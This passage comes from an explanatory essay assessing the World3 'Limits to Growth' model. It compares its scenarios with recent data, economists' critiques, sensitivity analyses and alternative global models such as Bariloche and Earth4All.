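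A peak in 2056 would not be a success for World3, though it could easily be presented as one because it would be closer in time to BAU2 than to the UN's projection. Population in BAU2 falls because hunger and poor health raise the death rate, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to fall because couples are having fewer children, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Their explanation is closer to SW, though in SW people choose small families as part of a wider turn away from growth. Life expectancy data would be needed to tell which kind of peak had occurred.

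### Fossil fuels and carbon dioxide

Fossil fuel use and CO2 do little to distinguish the scenarios, since resources shrink and pollution rises in all four during the 2020s. Fossil fuel use dropped in 2020, recovered quickly and reached a record in 2024. The excess of atmospheric CO2 over its 1900 level grew about 12% between 2019 and 2024, from about 113 to 127 parts per million.

Emissions can still test CT, though probably not in the way Herrington used them. Herrington compared CT's cuts in pollution emissions, 10% by 2020 and 48% by 2040, with the rise in total CO2 emissions. But in World3-03 the technology reduces emissions per unit of production. If it improves by 4% a year from 2002 and takes 20 years on average to come into use, with the delay spread over three stages, it cuts emissions per unit by about 11% by 2020 and 49% by 2040. These figures are so close to hers that she was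 very likely quoting the cut per unit, which total emissions can't disprove.

The world has at least kept pace with CT in cutting CO2 emissions per unit of economic output. Emissions from fossil fuels are about 50% higher than in 2000, but the world economy has roughly doubled, so emissions per unit have fallen by about a quarter. The same calculation gives a cut of 18% for CT by 2024. To reach CT's level in 2040, however, emissions per unit would have to fall by about 2.4% a year from now on, twice as fast as they have since 2000. CO2 is also only one pollutant, and CT assumes similar progress in crop yields and resource use.

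### Which scenarios do the figures favour?

BAU fits the data worst. In that scenario, industrial output per person and welfare should be level or falling by now, but both have risen, and there is no sign of a population peak. One such miss could be bad luck, but these are three of the most important variables in the model, and the errors all point towards a later downturn. Herrington's resource figures for BAU were probably wrong in its favour, so the case against it was already stronger in 2021 than she realised.

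SW is also far from what has happened, because industry has kept growing. This again shows only that people haven't adopted its policies.

BAU2 and CT still fit the data about equally well. Both correctly show industry growing and welfare rising slowly in these years, and both wrongly show food per person falling. The slow rise of the HDI fits BAU2 somewhat better, while the fall in emissions per unit of output fits CT somewhat better. Neither scenario fits clearly better than a forecast in which growth simply slows, because no part of the fit so far depends on a later decline.

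### What would count as the predicted decline?

World3 is not precise enough for changes over less than five years to matter, so a reasonable test for a downturn is that industrial output per person and food supply per person are both lower than five years earlier and still falling. The test uses both measures because industry alone could shrink as people prefer services, and food alone could dip after a run of poor harvests. In the BAU and BAU2 scenarios, both fall together, and life expectancy and population follow. Neither the 2008 nor the 2020 drop in industrial output meets this test, because output recovered within a few years.

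The fall should also begin without an outside shock. In 2026, the war of the United States and Israel against Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raised the price of oil. Partly for that reason, the research firm Interact Analysis cut its forecast for growth in world manufacturing this year from 2.9% to 2.6% (Wiley Industry News, *Slower growth in the global manufacturing industry in 2026*, 2026). If output had fallen instead, many people would have mistaken the effects of a blocked sea route for the start of a resource collapse.

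A shock can explain a fall in output only for so long, and a defender of the model could treat a war over resources as part of the collapse. The fairest rule is to wait about five years after a war or pandemic ends. If output has returned to its old peak by then, the shock explains the fall. If it hasn't, and either mines and wells are absorbing a growing share of the world's capital or pollution is visibly cutting harvests, the model's explanation is the better one.

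The deadlines below allow five years beyond most of the turning dates, to cover the imprecision of the curves.

| Scenario | Expected turn | Growth that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| BAU | Industrial output falling before 2030, population from about 2030 | Output per person still growing in 2030, or population still growing in 2035 |
| BAU2 | Welfare stops rising by about 2030, industry falls steeply from about 2040 | Welfare clearly rising in 2035, or output per person still growing in 2045 |
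| CT | Growth in welfare ends in the 2030s, industry declines gently from about 2040 | Output per person still growing in 2045 |
| SW | Output per person level from about 2020 | Already growing, but the test is fair only once the world adopts the policies |

"Clearly rising" has to mean rising by more than 0.001 a year, because UNDP often revises the index by more than that. A return to 0.005 a year would count strongly against BAU2. Nebel and colleagues put the collapse between 2024 and 2030, so their run will have failed if industry and food per person are still growing in 2035.

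BAU2 and CT place most of their downturns at the same dates, so continued growth would count against both. Telling them apart requires data on pollution and harvests. The evidence would favour BAU2 if average crop yields fell over five years or more in most regions while farmers could still get fertiliser and fuel. It would favour CT if yields kept rising and emissions per unit of output fell at the faster rate CT requires, even as the cost of the new technology began to slow industry.

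## Would prices and technology prevent the collapse?

Prices and technology have so far kept minerals and fuels from becoming scarce enough to stop growth, which is the economists' best argument against the resource collapse in BAU. The argument is weaker against the pollution collapse in BAU2, because polluters rarely pay for the damage they cause, so worsening pollution does little to raise their costs. In the CT scenario, technology improves quickly and growth still ends, but the decline depends on how much capital the modellers assumed new technology would need, so the scenario does not settle the dispute.

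### What happens in a market when a resource runs short

Suppose good copper ore becomes hard to find and the price of copper rises. Mining companies can make money from poorer ore, and they have more reason to look for new deposits. Scrap dealers collect old wire that used to go to landfill. Manufacturers switch to aluminium for power lines and glass fibre for telephone cables, and engineers design products that need less metal. These changes start long before the copper is gone, and nobody has to plan them.

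Passell, Roberts and Ross described this process in their 1972 review and blamed World3's bleak outlook for resources on its lack of prices. Robert Solow, an MIT economist who later won the Nobel prize, called the missing price system the most glaring defect of such models. He wrote in a 1973 essay that the collapse was closer to an assumption than a conclusion (extracts reprinted by Spodek in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read the book*). He argued that an economy is bound to overshoot if stocks are finite, use keeps accelerating and nothing slows it in advance, and that a giant computer is hardly needed to show this.

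In a passage that The New York Review of Books later quoted, another economist, Carl Kaysen, wrote that the most important question was what the limits are. He argued in 1972 that resources should be measured in economic terms rather than physical ones. Irrigation turns dry land into farmland, for example, so investment can move a limit that looks fixed.

Julian Simon took this idea furthest in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). People want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity or telephone calls. Simon argued that the amount of copper in the ground does not limit these services as long as people find other ways to provide them, and that a larger population has more ingenuity to draw on.

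The argument works well for a single metal but less well for energy, because every substitute takes energy to make. Passell and colleagues accepted that cheap energy was the real long-run constraint. They wrote that with enough of it, people could extract minerals from seawater, and they expected nuclear fusion to provide a virtually unlimited supply within 50 years. No fusion power station had been built when that period ended in 2022, so the critics' optimism rested partly on a long-range forecast that also failed.

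The 1970s provide an example of the price mechanism. According to Macmillan's *Natural Resources and Growth, Revisited*, part of an economics textbook, oil consumption and income per person in the United States rose almost in step before 1973. After the price of oil jumped, Americans bought smaller cars and industry worked hard to cut its energy bills.

World3 reproduces some effects of prices, since shortages draw more capital into mining and farming. But in BAU, a shortage never leads people to use a resource more sparingly or find more of it.

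### Does technology improve in steps or continuously?

Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed the 1972 book in *The Washington Post* on the day it was launched. They objected that the 1972 team had biased its case by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology could improve only in occasional steps. They added, in a paragraph quoted by Gordon (1976) in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, that any reflection of reality in the model soon fades, "but the computer keeps right on charting precise lines for nearly 150 years."

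Passell and colleagues made the same objection to the one-off improvements in the 1972 runs. They thought technical progress was itself exponential, and complained that the MIT team had offered no evidence against the estimates of exponential progress.

If the economy grows by 4% a year and the resources needed for each unit of output fall by a steady percentage each year, resource use grows at roughly 4% minus that percentage. The table applies the earlier formula for mineral reserves to World3's 250-year supply.

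| Improvement in efficiency | Growth in resource use | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% a year | 60 years |
| A single fourfold saving at the start | 4% a year | 93 years |
| 1% a year | 3% a year | 71 years |
| 2% a year | 2% a year | 90 years |
| 3% a year | 1% a year | 125 years |
| 4% a year | None | 250 years |
| 4.4% a year or more | Falls by at least 0.4% a year | Forever |

The last row is possible because total future use is finite if annual use keeps falling by a fixed percentage. If use falls by 0.4% every year, all future use adds up to 1 ÷ 0.004, or 250 years' worth at the starting rate.

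Kneese and Ridker were therefore right that the choice between steps and steady progress can decide the outcome. But a steady efficiency improvement of 1% a year, which would be a respectable record, postpones depletion by only 11 years. The delay becomes much longer when efficiency improves almost as fast as the economy grows.

Slower growth would help just as much. Gordon, an economist at the same institute as Kneese and Ridker, extrapolated the growth rate of the time to show how absurd the results become. An average world income of about $900, growing at 3.1% a year, reaches $42,000 by 2100 and more than $9 million by 2276. Long before then, he argued, people would reconsider what they wanted more income for. He expected growth to level off in an S-shaped curve even without resource shortages. If the economy grew by only 2% a year, efficiency gains of 2.4% would be enough to make the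 resources in the table last forever.

### What did Nordhaus find when he changed the assumptions?

*Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) recounts that Forrester had challenged anyone with a better world model to publish it in the same detail as his own. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, responded in 1973 with a paper subtitled "Measurement without Data". The paper directly attacked Forrester's model, the prototype of World3, but Bardi, who has written a history of the debate, considers it an attack on *The Limits to Growth* as well.

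Nordhaus reran Forrester's model but let population growth slow as people became richer, technology keep improving, and other inputs replace scarce resources. The results changed dramatically, and he concluded that the predicted collapse depended on assumptions for which Forrester had offered little evidence.

Forrester and two colleagues replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) that Nordhaus had taken single relationships out of the model and compared them with data in which many things were changing at once. This is a fair warning about how to test one equation, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to its assumptions. The objection about population is also weaker against World3, in which families already become smaller as incomes rise. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus said the MIT team's real contribution was to make explicit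 and quantitative what people had previously grasped only as an impression.

When the second book came out, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, replaced the computer model with an equation short enough to solve by hand. Output depends on labour, capital, land and resources, and technology raises what all of them produce together. With the shares of income that he considered realistic, the equation becomes

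growth in output per person = (technical progress − 0.2 × population growth − 0.1 × yearly fall in resource use) ÷ 0.8

The 0.1 is the share of income that goes to resources, and the 0.2 is the share that goes to resources and land combined. Nordhaus assumed that population grows by 1% a year and that resource use falls by 0.5% a year as the stock runs down. Without technical progress, output per person shrinks by about 0.3% a year. Progress of 0.25% a year is enough to stop the decline. Technical progress in rich countries had historically been 1% to 2% a year, which gives growth in output per person of 0.9% to 2.2% a year.

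Even the version without technical progress contains no collapse. Incomes fall by 0.3% a year, so they take more than two centuries to halve. The equation avoids a sudden fall because it assumes that labour and capital can always make up for missing resources, so resources never take more than a tenth of income, however scarce they become. World3 makes nearly the opposite assumption, that industry needs a fixed amount of material for a given level of income, and this explains much of the difference between the two models' results.

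Nordhaus showed that if a resource is essential, meaning that production always needs some minimum amount of it, output must eventually fall as fast as the use of the resource does. In that case, a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." He concluded that theory alone could not settle the dispute and that the answer depended on how easily people can substitute one input for another and how fast technology improves.

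Nordhaus then combined the available studies to estimate how much all resource and environmental limits would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. He got a total of 0.31 percentage points a year, half of it from the rising cost of energy. Growth in output per person would drop from 1.6% to 1.29% a year, so by 2050 incomes would be about 2.5 times their 1980 level instead of 3 times. That loss is noticeable but far smaller than the collapse in BAU. He called these figures extremely tentative and noted that they left out problems such as tropical deforestation.

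### Have minerals and fuels become scarcer?

If resources were running short, their prices should have risen. Nordhaus compared American resource prices with wages from 1870 to 1989 to measure how much of each resource an hour's pay could buy. Between 1880 and 1970, coal and oil became five to six and a half times cheaper by this measure. The prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by about 2% a year over the century as a whole. But from around 1970 to 1989, most prices were stable or rising, though only zinc and standing timber became much more expensive.

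The long fall in resource prices relative to wages is strong evidence that technology outpaced depletion for a century. The break in that trend around 1970 is harder to interpret. Nordhaus did not think it showed a major turn towards scarcity, and he was probably right, because US wages also grew more slowly after 1973. Still, the break means that the economists' strongest evidence predates *The Limits to Growth*.

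Mining productivity is a more direct test of World3, because the model represents depletion as a growing need for capital. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour rose by 6% a year in American copper mines, compared with 0.7% in business generally. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5% a year. These figures exclude the cost of machinery, which is important in mining, but they suggest that technology more than offset depletion in copper and, at least for a time, failed to do so in oil and gas. Nordhaus reported that depletion and pollution control together accounted for about a sixth of the slowdown in American productivity growth in the 1970s.

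In 1980 Simon tested his theory with a public bet, inviting the ecologist Paul Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

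The result depended a lot on timing. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them. Nordhaus had also noticed that most resource prices fell in the 1980s, but he warned against drawing strong conclusions because the business cycle probably explained much of the fall.

Ehrlich's wins in other decades do not contradict the long decline that Nordhaus found, because the bet compared metal prices with prices in general and Nordhaus compared them with wages. If a metal's price rises by half and wages double, both after inflation, the metal costs more relative to other goods, but an hour's work buys a third more of it. Comparing metal prices with wages therefore favors Simon's side of the argument more than comparing them with other prices does.

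The price record since 1972 is mixed. Copper cost about $1,100 a ton that year, or roughly $8,000 in 2024 money, and a little over $9,000 in 2024. That is a small increase for a metal with only 21 years of supply in the 1972 reserve table. Oil rose much more, from around $3 or less a barrel in 1972, which is under $25 in 2024 money, to about $80 in 2024. Producers' agreements and wars explain part of the increase, but oil has not become cheaper, which is what Simon's theory suggests should happen.

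Copper reserves have grown despite heavy use. The 1972 table listed 308 million tons. Mines have since produced more than twice that amount, and the US Geological Survey put the remaining reserves at about 980 million tons in 2024. At that year's rate of mining, they would last 43 years, compared with 36 years in the table. Companies have little reason to pay for exploration that will not bring in money for half a century, so they tend to keep a few decades' supply on their books. The number of years that reserves would last is therefore a poor guide to when copper will run out, as it was in 1972.

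### Why do prices work less well for pollution?

Solow agreed that the price system has an important flaw when it comes to pollution. Nobody owns the air, so nobody can charge for its use the way a mining company charges for its ore. Factories, power plants and drivers therefore pay little or nothing to release waste into the environment, and they produce too much of it. Solow proposed a tax on each unit of waste, which would encourage cleaner methods and make dirty products more expensive.

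Solow thought pollution control would be affordable. The United States was spending about 1% of national income on it in 1970, and he cited an estimate that an active policy would cost about 2% by 2000. Since the economy grew by around 4% a year, the full bill would equal half of one year's growth. This was a good forecast. The US Environmental Protection Agency later put actual spending at 2.1% in 1990 and expected 2.6% to 2.8% in 2000. Stopping growth, by contrast, would only keep pollution at its existing level, when the aim was to cut it by half or more.

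Spodek, who admires *The Limits to Growth*, rejects this approach. He argues that some pollution violates other people's rights and that a market based on it is coercive, whatever price the polluter pays. His argument is about justice rather than whether growth will end, but it points to a gap in Solow's case. A tax on waste works only if a government introduces it, and no shortage forces a government to do so.

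Societies might be able to control pollution at a modest cost and still lack the will or skill to do it, a problem Nordhaus called the political limit. The treatment of fossil fuels suggests that he was right to worry. The International Monetary Fund estimated that governments subsidised them by $7 trillion in 2022, or about 7% of the world's income. Only $1.3 trillion of this came from selling fuel below the cost of supplying it. Most of the rest was damage to health and the climate that users did not pay for, so the total depends on how one values that damage. On either figure, fuel was sold for less than its full cost, which encouraged people to use more of it.

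Economists have also raised their estimates of the climate damage that prices would need to reflect. In 1992 Nordhaus thought the highest justifiable tax on greenhouse gases was $5 to $10 per ton of carbon. In 2017 he put the damage at $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about $114 per ton of carbon. After inflation, that is roughly seven to fifteen times his earlier figure. If he underestimated climate damage that badly in 1992, he also underestimated how much it would slow growth, which he had put at 0.03 percentage points a year.

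His 1992 paper includes a simple version of a pollution limit that works much like the one in BAU2. Suppose that a doubling of carbon dioxide, an extra 600 billion tons of carbon in the air, would be catastrophic. If two thirds of emissions stay in the air, for 120 years on average, the highest emissions that the world could sustain are

600 ÷ 120 ÷ ⅔ = 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year

Emissions were then about 6 billion tons, and fossil fuels alone now release more than 10 billion. Nordhaus did not claim that the threshold or the other assumptions were realistic, so the number should not be taken as a real limit. But the example shows that growth can continue under such a limit only if emissions per unit of output keep falling, even if copper gets cheaper or farming improves.

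### Does the technology scenario show that invention is not enough?

Meadows and colleagues answered the technology objection from the start. They called technological optimism the most common and most dangerous reaction to their findings, because a new technology can relieve the symptoms of growth without addressing its causes. The 2004 version of the CT scenario is the strongest form of this reply. It addresses Kneese and Ridker's complaint by having technologies improve by as much as 4% a year instead of in single steps. Industry still declines from about 2040.

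CT declines because new technology takes 20 years to come into use and needs extra capital. In the earlier worked example, industry stops growing if the capital needed for each unit of output rises from 3 to about 4.7. CT would therefore decline only if technology raised that capital requirement by more than 50%, unless some other pressure was already holding industry back.

American figures for pollution control suggest that the cost could be lower. Industry in the worked example reinvests 35% of its output and needs 23% to replace what wears out, which leaves 12% for growth. Pollution control at 2.7% of national income would take about 8% of industrial output if industry made up a third of the economy and paid the whole bill. Industry would still grow, but more slowly. But the American spending paid for a limited clean-up of air and water. CT also has to save resources and raise crop yields,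 and the last part of any clean-up usually costs more than the first.

World3 leaves out general productivity growth, which would counter the scenario's rising need for capital. Nordhaus's figures for technical progress put this growth at 1% to 2% a year, measured as the increase in what an economy produces from the same labour, capital and materials. If industry improved at that rate, it would take 23 to 45 years to offset a 57% increase in the capital it needs.

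Clean technology doesn't always cost more. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new solar plants became 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Solar power still fits World3's assumption that clean technology needs capital, since nearly all of its cost is capital, but that capital has become far cheaper than the modellers could have expected in 2004.

CT is therefore a useful warning that technology can arrive too late or cost too much, but it isn't evidence that this will happen, because the modellers chose the delay and the costs. Passell and colleagues, who held the opposite view, could point to a long history of technical progress, but they had no more proof than the MIT team that it would continue fast enough, or in the technologies that reduce pollution.

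### Can economies grow while using less?

Efficiency has improved since 1970, but much more slowly than the economy has grown. The UN Environment Programme's 2024 *Global Resources Outlook* estimates that the world used about 30 billion tons of materials in 1970 and 107 billion in 2024. The world economy grew almost fivefold over the same period, so the materials needed for each unit of output fell by roughly a quarter, or 0.6% a year. Improving at that rate would make the resources in the depletion table above last about six years longer. The UN total includes crops, timber and sand as well as metals and fuels, so the comparison is rough, but 0.6% is far below the 4% a year needed to keep resource use constant in that example.

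Decoupling is relative when resource use or emissions grow more slowly than the economy, and absolute when they fall while the economy grows. Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies and found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, while absolute decoupling was rare. Some apparent cases of decoupling disappear when researchers count the materials and energy used to make imported goods, because a country can reduce its own emissions by importing steel instead of making it.

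For carbon dioxide, some countries have passed this stricter test. Vogel and Hickel (2023) studied 36 rich countries between 2013 and 2019, counting the emissions from their imports. In 11 of them, including Britain, Germany and France, emissions fell while the economy grew. So growth does not always require more pollution, contrary to what BAU2 assumes. But at the rates those 11 countries achieved, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

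Solow's position softened as this evidence accumulated. In 2009 he wrote that the situation might have changed in the decades since he attacked the "Doomsday Models", and that it would probably become more important to study economic growth, natural resources and environmental limits together. He had always thought that governments would have to act on pollution, but he now thought the limits themselves might matter more than he had believed.

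## How far do the results depend on the model's structure and numbers?

Plausible changes to World3's numbers can move its peaks by decades and raise or lower peak population by billions, but in most runs growth still ends in decline. The decline comes mainly from the model's structure, in which nothing refills the stock of resources and industry never gets better at using its capital. Models with other structures have produced slower growth, separate regional crises, or a world that meets most people's basic needs. The case for collapse therefore depends more on whether World3's structure is right than on any one number.

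### What happens when the numbers change?

*Models of Doom* (1973), an early and detailed test by a group at the University of Sussex in England, found that the MIT results were very sensitive to a few assumptions, which the group considered too pessimistic. Its most important change was to add continuing technical progress in areas where the MIT team had left it out, such as finding resources and controlling pollution. This postponed the collapse indefinitely, but it requires considerable progress. If industry grows by 4% a year, resource efficiency has to improve by about 3% a year for World3's 250-year supply to last until 2100.

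Meadows and colleagues replied in a chapter of the same book. They listed five main areas of disagreement and accused the Sussex group of applying small-scale reasoning to a large-scale problem. They also objected that the group had offered no model of its own and had not specified which inventions and social changes would allow growth to continue. Critics don't need a rival model to show that a result depends on an assumption, although the complaint is fair as a criticism of the book. Herrington added in her thesis that the group had judged World3 by the standards of linear modelling, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Her point may answer part of the technical review, but not the experiment with technical progress.

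Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) tested the parameters more systematically. They changed each one by a small percentage to see which had the most effect, then changed the most influential ones together. According to *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019), altering just three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the population collapse: the capital-output ratio, the lifetime of industrial capital, and the share of industrial output that people consume.

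In the earlier worked example, investment adds about 11% to industrial capital each year and depreciation removes about 7%. Growth is the small difference between these rates, so modest changes to both can nearly eliminate or nearly double it.

| | Standard values | 10% changes that slow industry | 10% changes that speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio | 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Share of output consumed | 43% | 47.3% | 38.7% |
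| Lifetime of capital | 14 years | 12.6 years | 15.4 years |
| Growth of capital per year | 3.9% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| How long a 250-year supply lasts if use grows at that rate | 60 years | 130 years | 40 years |

Vermeulen and de Jongh tried both combinations, and the collapse presumably disappeared in the slower one. If so, it disappeared because industrial growth almost stopped, which delayed the resource shortage until about 2100, when the run ends. Their result shows how fragile World3's dates are, but it gives little reason to expect continued growth.

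De Jongh (1978) continued this work, and Herrington cites it as further evidence that small changes can greatly alter a scenario. Rodrigo Castro, an Argentine modeller, revived the objection in a 2012 paper titled *Arguments on the imminence of global collapse are premature when based on simulation models*, which appeared in the same journal as Turner's earlier warning of an imminent collapse.

Turner replied in 2013 by rerunning World3 with the critics' parameter changes. According to Herrington, Turner confirmed that the model can be sensitive, but his altered runs still overshot and collapsed. This seems to contradict Vermeulen and de Jongh. Both could be right if industry declined in the altered runs but population did not collapse before 2100.

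Turner's test was a reasonable way to check whether the general pattern survives those changes, but it doesn't address Castro's objection to the claim that collapse is imminent. Turner had dated the start of the collapse to about 2015, and if a 10% change can move the peak by decades, that date is unreliable even if a peak comes eventually. Checking for some decline is also a weak test, because industry in the model depends on a stock that can only shrink.

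### A million runs

Heath and colleagues tested the numbers much more broadly. They ran the 1974 version of World3 a million times, each time drawing every parameter at random from a range around its standard value. Where the original data were too limited to calculate a range, they chose one themselves, typically letting a parameter vary by 5% to 10% if it was based on three or more sources and by 15% to 20% if it was based on intuition or a single source. They admitted that these widths were essentially arbitrary.

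The results varied widely. The middle 90% of the runs spanned almost 3.8 billion people in 2030, compared with a population peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. For 2000, the typical deviation in industrial output per person was about $110, compared with a standard value of $300. Pollution was the least certain, with a typical deviation of up to 3.6 times its 1970 level. Yet more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run. In only two of a sample of 100 runs did population keep rising slowly until 2100.

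This is compatible with the 1976 result because Vermeulen and de Jongh chose changes that reinforce one another, whereas Heath and colleagues drew each parameter independently. If three parameters each have a typical error of 10%, the chance that all three are off by at least that much in the directions that slow industry is about 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16, or 1 in 250. But real errors may not be independent. A modeller who overestimated industry's productivity might have got several of these numbers wrong for the same reason.

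Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, argue that most of the early in-depth studies reached some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the parameters too generically. Changing every parameter by 10%, for example, treats a well-measured birth rate and a guess about pollution as equally uncertain. The million runs partly avoid this problem. They also weaken a claim by Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, that the MIT team had to tune sensitive parameters to get its published results. Almost any values in these ranges produce a collapse, so the team did not need tuning to get one, though it may have needed tuning to get the dates.

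Defenders of the model treat this stability as a strength. *Believing Cassandra*, a sympathetic account of the project, argues that collapse follows almost regardless of whether the estimates are optimistic or pessimistic. But if the result hardly depends on the numbers, it must come from the rules that connect them, and all million runs share those rules. Heath and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which in their view makes a collapse "nearly guaranteed". Adding one might not prevent it, and they cite a 2012 energy model in which total energy production drops sharply after 2060 despite strong growth in renewables.

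### Can one variable stand for all resources or all pollution?

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian energy scientist, studied World3's program line by line and was astonished by its two broadest variables. In *Energy at the Crossroads*, he called it "extraordinarily meaningless" to add up resources as different as oil and phosphate rock. Oil is relatively limited but other fuels can replace it, whereas phosphate has no substitute but its deposits are immense. He made the same objection to the pollution variable, which combines short-lived gases with long-lived radioactive waste.

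Combining resources into a single stock can make the model either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose a world has 10 units of a vital material that nothing can replace and 90 units of everything else. When the vital material is gone, industry stops, but World3 would show 90% of resources remaining and no rise in extraction costs. But if solar power replaces coal and oil, industry no longer needs much of the stock, yet World3 would still make industrial output depend on how much of it is left.

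World3 combines pollutants into a single index, but governments usually deal with them one at a time. In 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. A single index would show one trend for both, and its direction would depend on how each was weighted. World3 also gives the whole mixture one delay and one rate of removal, so its pollution collapse is most relevant to substances that build up slowly and last a long time.

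### What does a world average hide?

World3 also averages across people, so, as Hayes pointed out, its figure for food per person cannot show how unequally food is distributed. This also affects the model's death rate. Suppose everyone has 1.25 times the food needed for subsistence. World3's table then gives a food factor of 1.05 for life expectancy. If half the people instead have twice the subsistence level and the other half have only half of it, the average is still 1.25, but the factors are 1.2 and 0.5, which average 0.85. Life expectancy would be about a fifth lower, but World3 would still use 1.05. Modellers can adjust the table to fit today's inequality, but it still won't show the effect of a change in inequality.

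Averages can also make a crisis look more sudden than it would be. If ten regions of equal size each lost half their output in a single year, with five years between one region's crisis and the next, world output would fall by only 5% of its original level every five years. World3 treats the world as one region, so it can't show regions peaking at different times. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel divided the world into ten regions for the next report to the Club of Rome, *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974). They expected regional collapses at different times and for different reasons instead of a single global one.

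World3 leaves out politics, and global models that included it did not do well. Castro and Jacovkis (2015), in *Global models and applied mathematics*, recall that in GLOBUS, a 1980s model, the political systems of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland came out as more stable than those of Western Europe. All three communist governments lost power in 1989. Castro and Jacovkis also note that stopping growth would affect the rich and the poor very differently, which a world average cannot show.

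The usual defence is that World3 does not need such detail. Turner (2008) quotes the 1972 team as being interested only in "broad behavior modes", such as whether growth levels off or overshoots. Very small models can reveal such patterns. Hayes gives the example of the Lotka-Volterra predator-prey model, which uses only two equations and four parameters to explain why wolf and moose numbers rise and fall in cycles. More detail also means more numbers to estimate, and World3 already has over 400. Castro and Jacovkis see no necessary link between a model's mathematical complexity and the accuracy of its forecasts.

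This is a good defence of using World3 to show how delays and limits can cause overshoot. It is much weaker when the missing detail would change the broad behaviour, as regional differences do in the example above and as prices, which World3 also lacks, could. A forecast of collapse in the real world has to include whatever might prevent it, although a simple model is enough to show that collapse is possible.

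### Which assumptions did Donella Meadows doubt?

Only 33 of World3's roughly 150 equations describe stocks and flows, which have to balance. Hayes found that most of the model's complexity lies in the remaining equations, whose form the modellers could choose much more freely. For instance, they could multiply or add the factors that determine life expectancy. If health services disappeared, multiplying would reduce life expectancy to zero, while adding would only remove the contribution from health services. The modellers multiplied, but kept the result between 20 and 80 years.

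In *Groping in the Dark* (1982), a review of the first decade of global models, Donella Meadows expressed high confidence in World3's basic conclusions and fairly high confidence in most of its feedback loops, but called some of its numbers "pure guesses". She considered three structural assumptions both doubtful and influential: the constant capital-output ratio, the rule that investment gets what is left over, and the small role of labour. All three concern the capital sector, which also contains the three parameters that Vermeulen and de Jongh changed.

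A constant capital-output ratio means each new factory adds as much output as the last. If returns diminished instead, growth would slow before any shortage. Diminishing returns would also soften a decline, because companies would close their least productive factories first. General productivity growth would lower the ratio and prolong growth.

The leftover rule has little effect on when the resource collapse happens. If people cut their consumption from 43% of industrial output to 33% and invested the difference, industry could keep going with 52% of its capital tied up in extraction, compared with 39% before. But resource use is so high by that point that this would delay the collapse by only about two years. The same change would help more in the pollution collapse, where farming could take up to 34% of output, compared with 24%, before industry began to shrink.

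Labour rarely limits output in World3, so extra people consume and pollute but usually add nothing to production. If resource extraction takes half of industry's capital, output halves, however many people are looking for work. Economists commonly use a formula in which labour accounts for about two thirds of output and capital for one third. With the same workforce, halving the capital reduces output by only 21%. The formula may overstate how easily people can replace machines, since more workers cannot run a steelworks without a furnace. The true effect probably lies in between, so the resource collapse would be milder than in World3, though it might still happen.

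### What do differently built models show?

In 1974, researchers at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina presented the Bariloche model, a developing country's answer to World3. The English edition, *Catastrophe or New Society?*, followed in 1976. Castro and Jacovkis describe the model's aim as outlining a path to sustainable development instead of predicting doom. UNESCO later used an interactive version to teach planning.

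The Bariloche model distributed labour and capital among food, housing, education and other uses to maximise life expectancy in each of four regions, rather than extending past habits into the future. In its main results, Latin America and Africa could meet everyone's basic needs within about a generation, while Asia ran short of farmland. The team assumed that minerals and pollution would not limit growth during this period, so a collapse like those in BAU or BAU2 could not occur. The model therefore doesn't refute World3, but it does show that, if resources are sufficient, poverty depends largely on how societies use what they have.

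Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, took a different approach in *2052* (2012) and forecast what he thought would actually happen over the next forty years. He expected people to respond to environmental problems, but too slowly. Population would peak at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s, and the world economy would keep growing slowly until around mid-century. According to Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* (2012), he feared global warming would become devastating some time after that, as burning forests released carbon instead of absorbing it. He thought war was likely to come earlier. His population forecast has already failed, since the world had 8.2 billion people by 2024.

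Randers also co-wrote *Earth for All* (2022) with five others. It is the main book of the Earth4All project, which no longer centres on a sharp worldwide decline. The book has two main scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", the economy keeps growing, but inequality and social tension increase and the world warms by about 2.5°C by 2100. The authors warn that some regions could still collapse. In "Giant Leap", governments reduce poverty and inequality, empower women, and transform food and energy, which keeps warming below 2°C.

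The Earth4All model represents workers, public spending, finance and climate in more detail than World3. *Which world population projection should we trust*, from the Dutch demographic institute NIDI, ranks the Club of Rome's population model as the most complex of four because population, economy and ecology affect one another in it. But the Earth4All model has no single stock of resources that can bring industry to a halt, so it cannot produce the collapse in World3's BAU scenario. Neither model's result is better evidence than the other's about whether that collapse will happen. But one of World3's own authors has since changed their view of which dangers deserve the most attention.

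### What are such models for?
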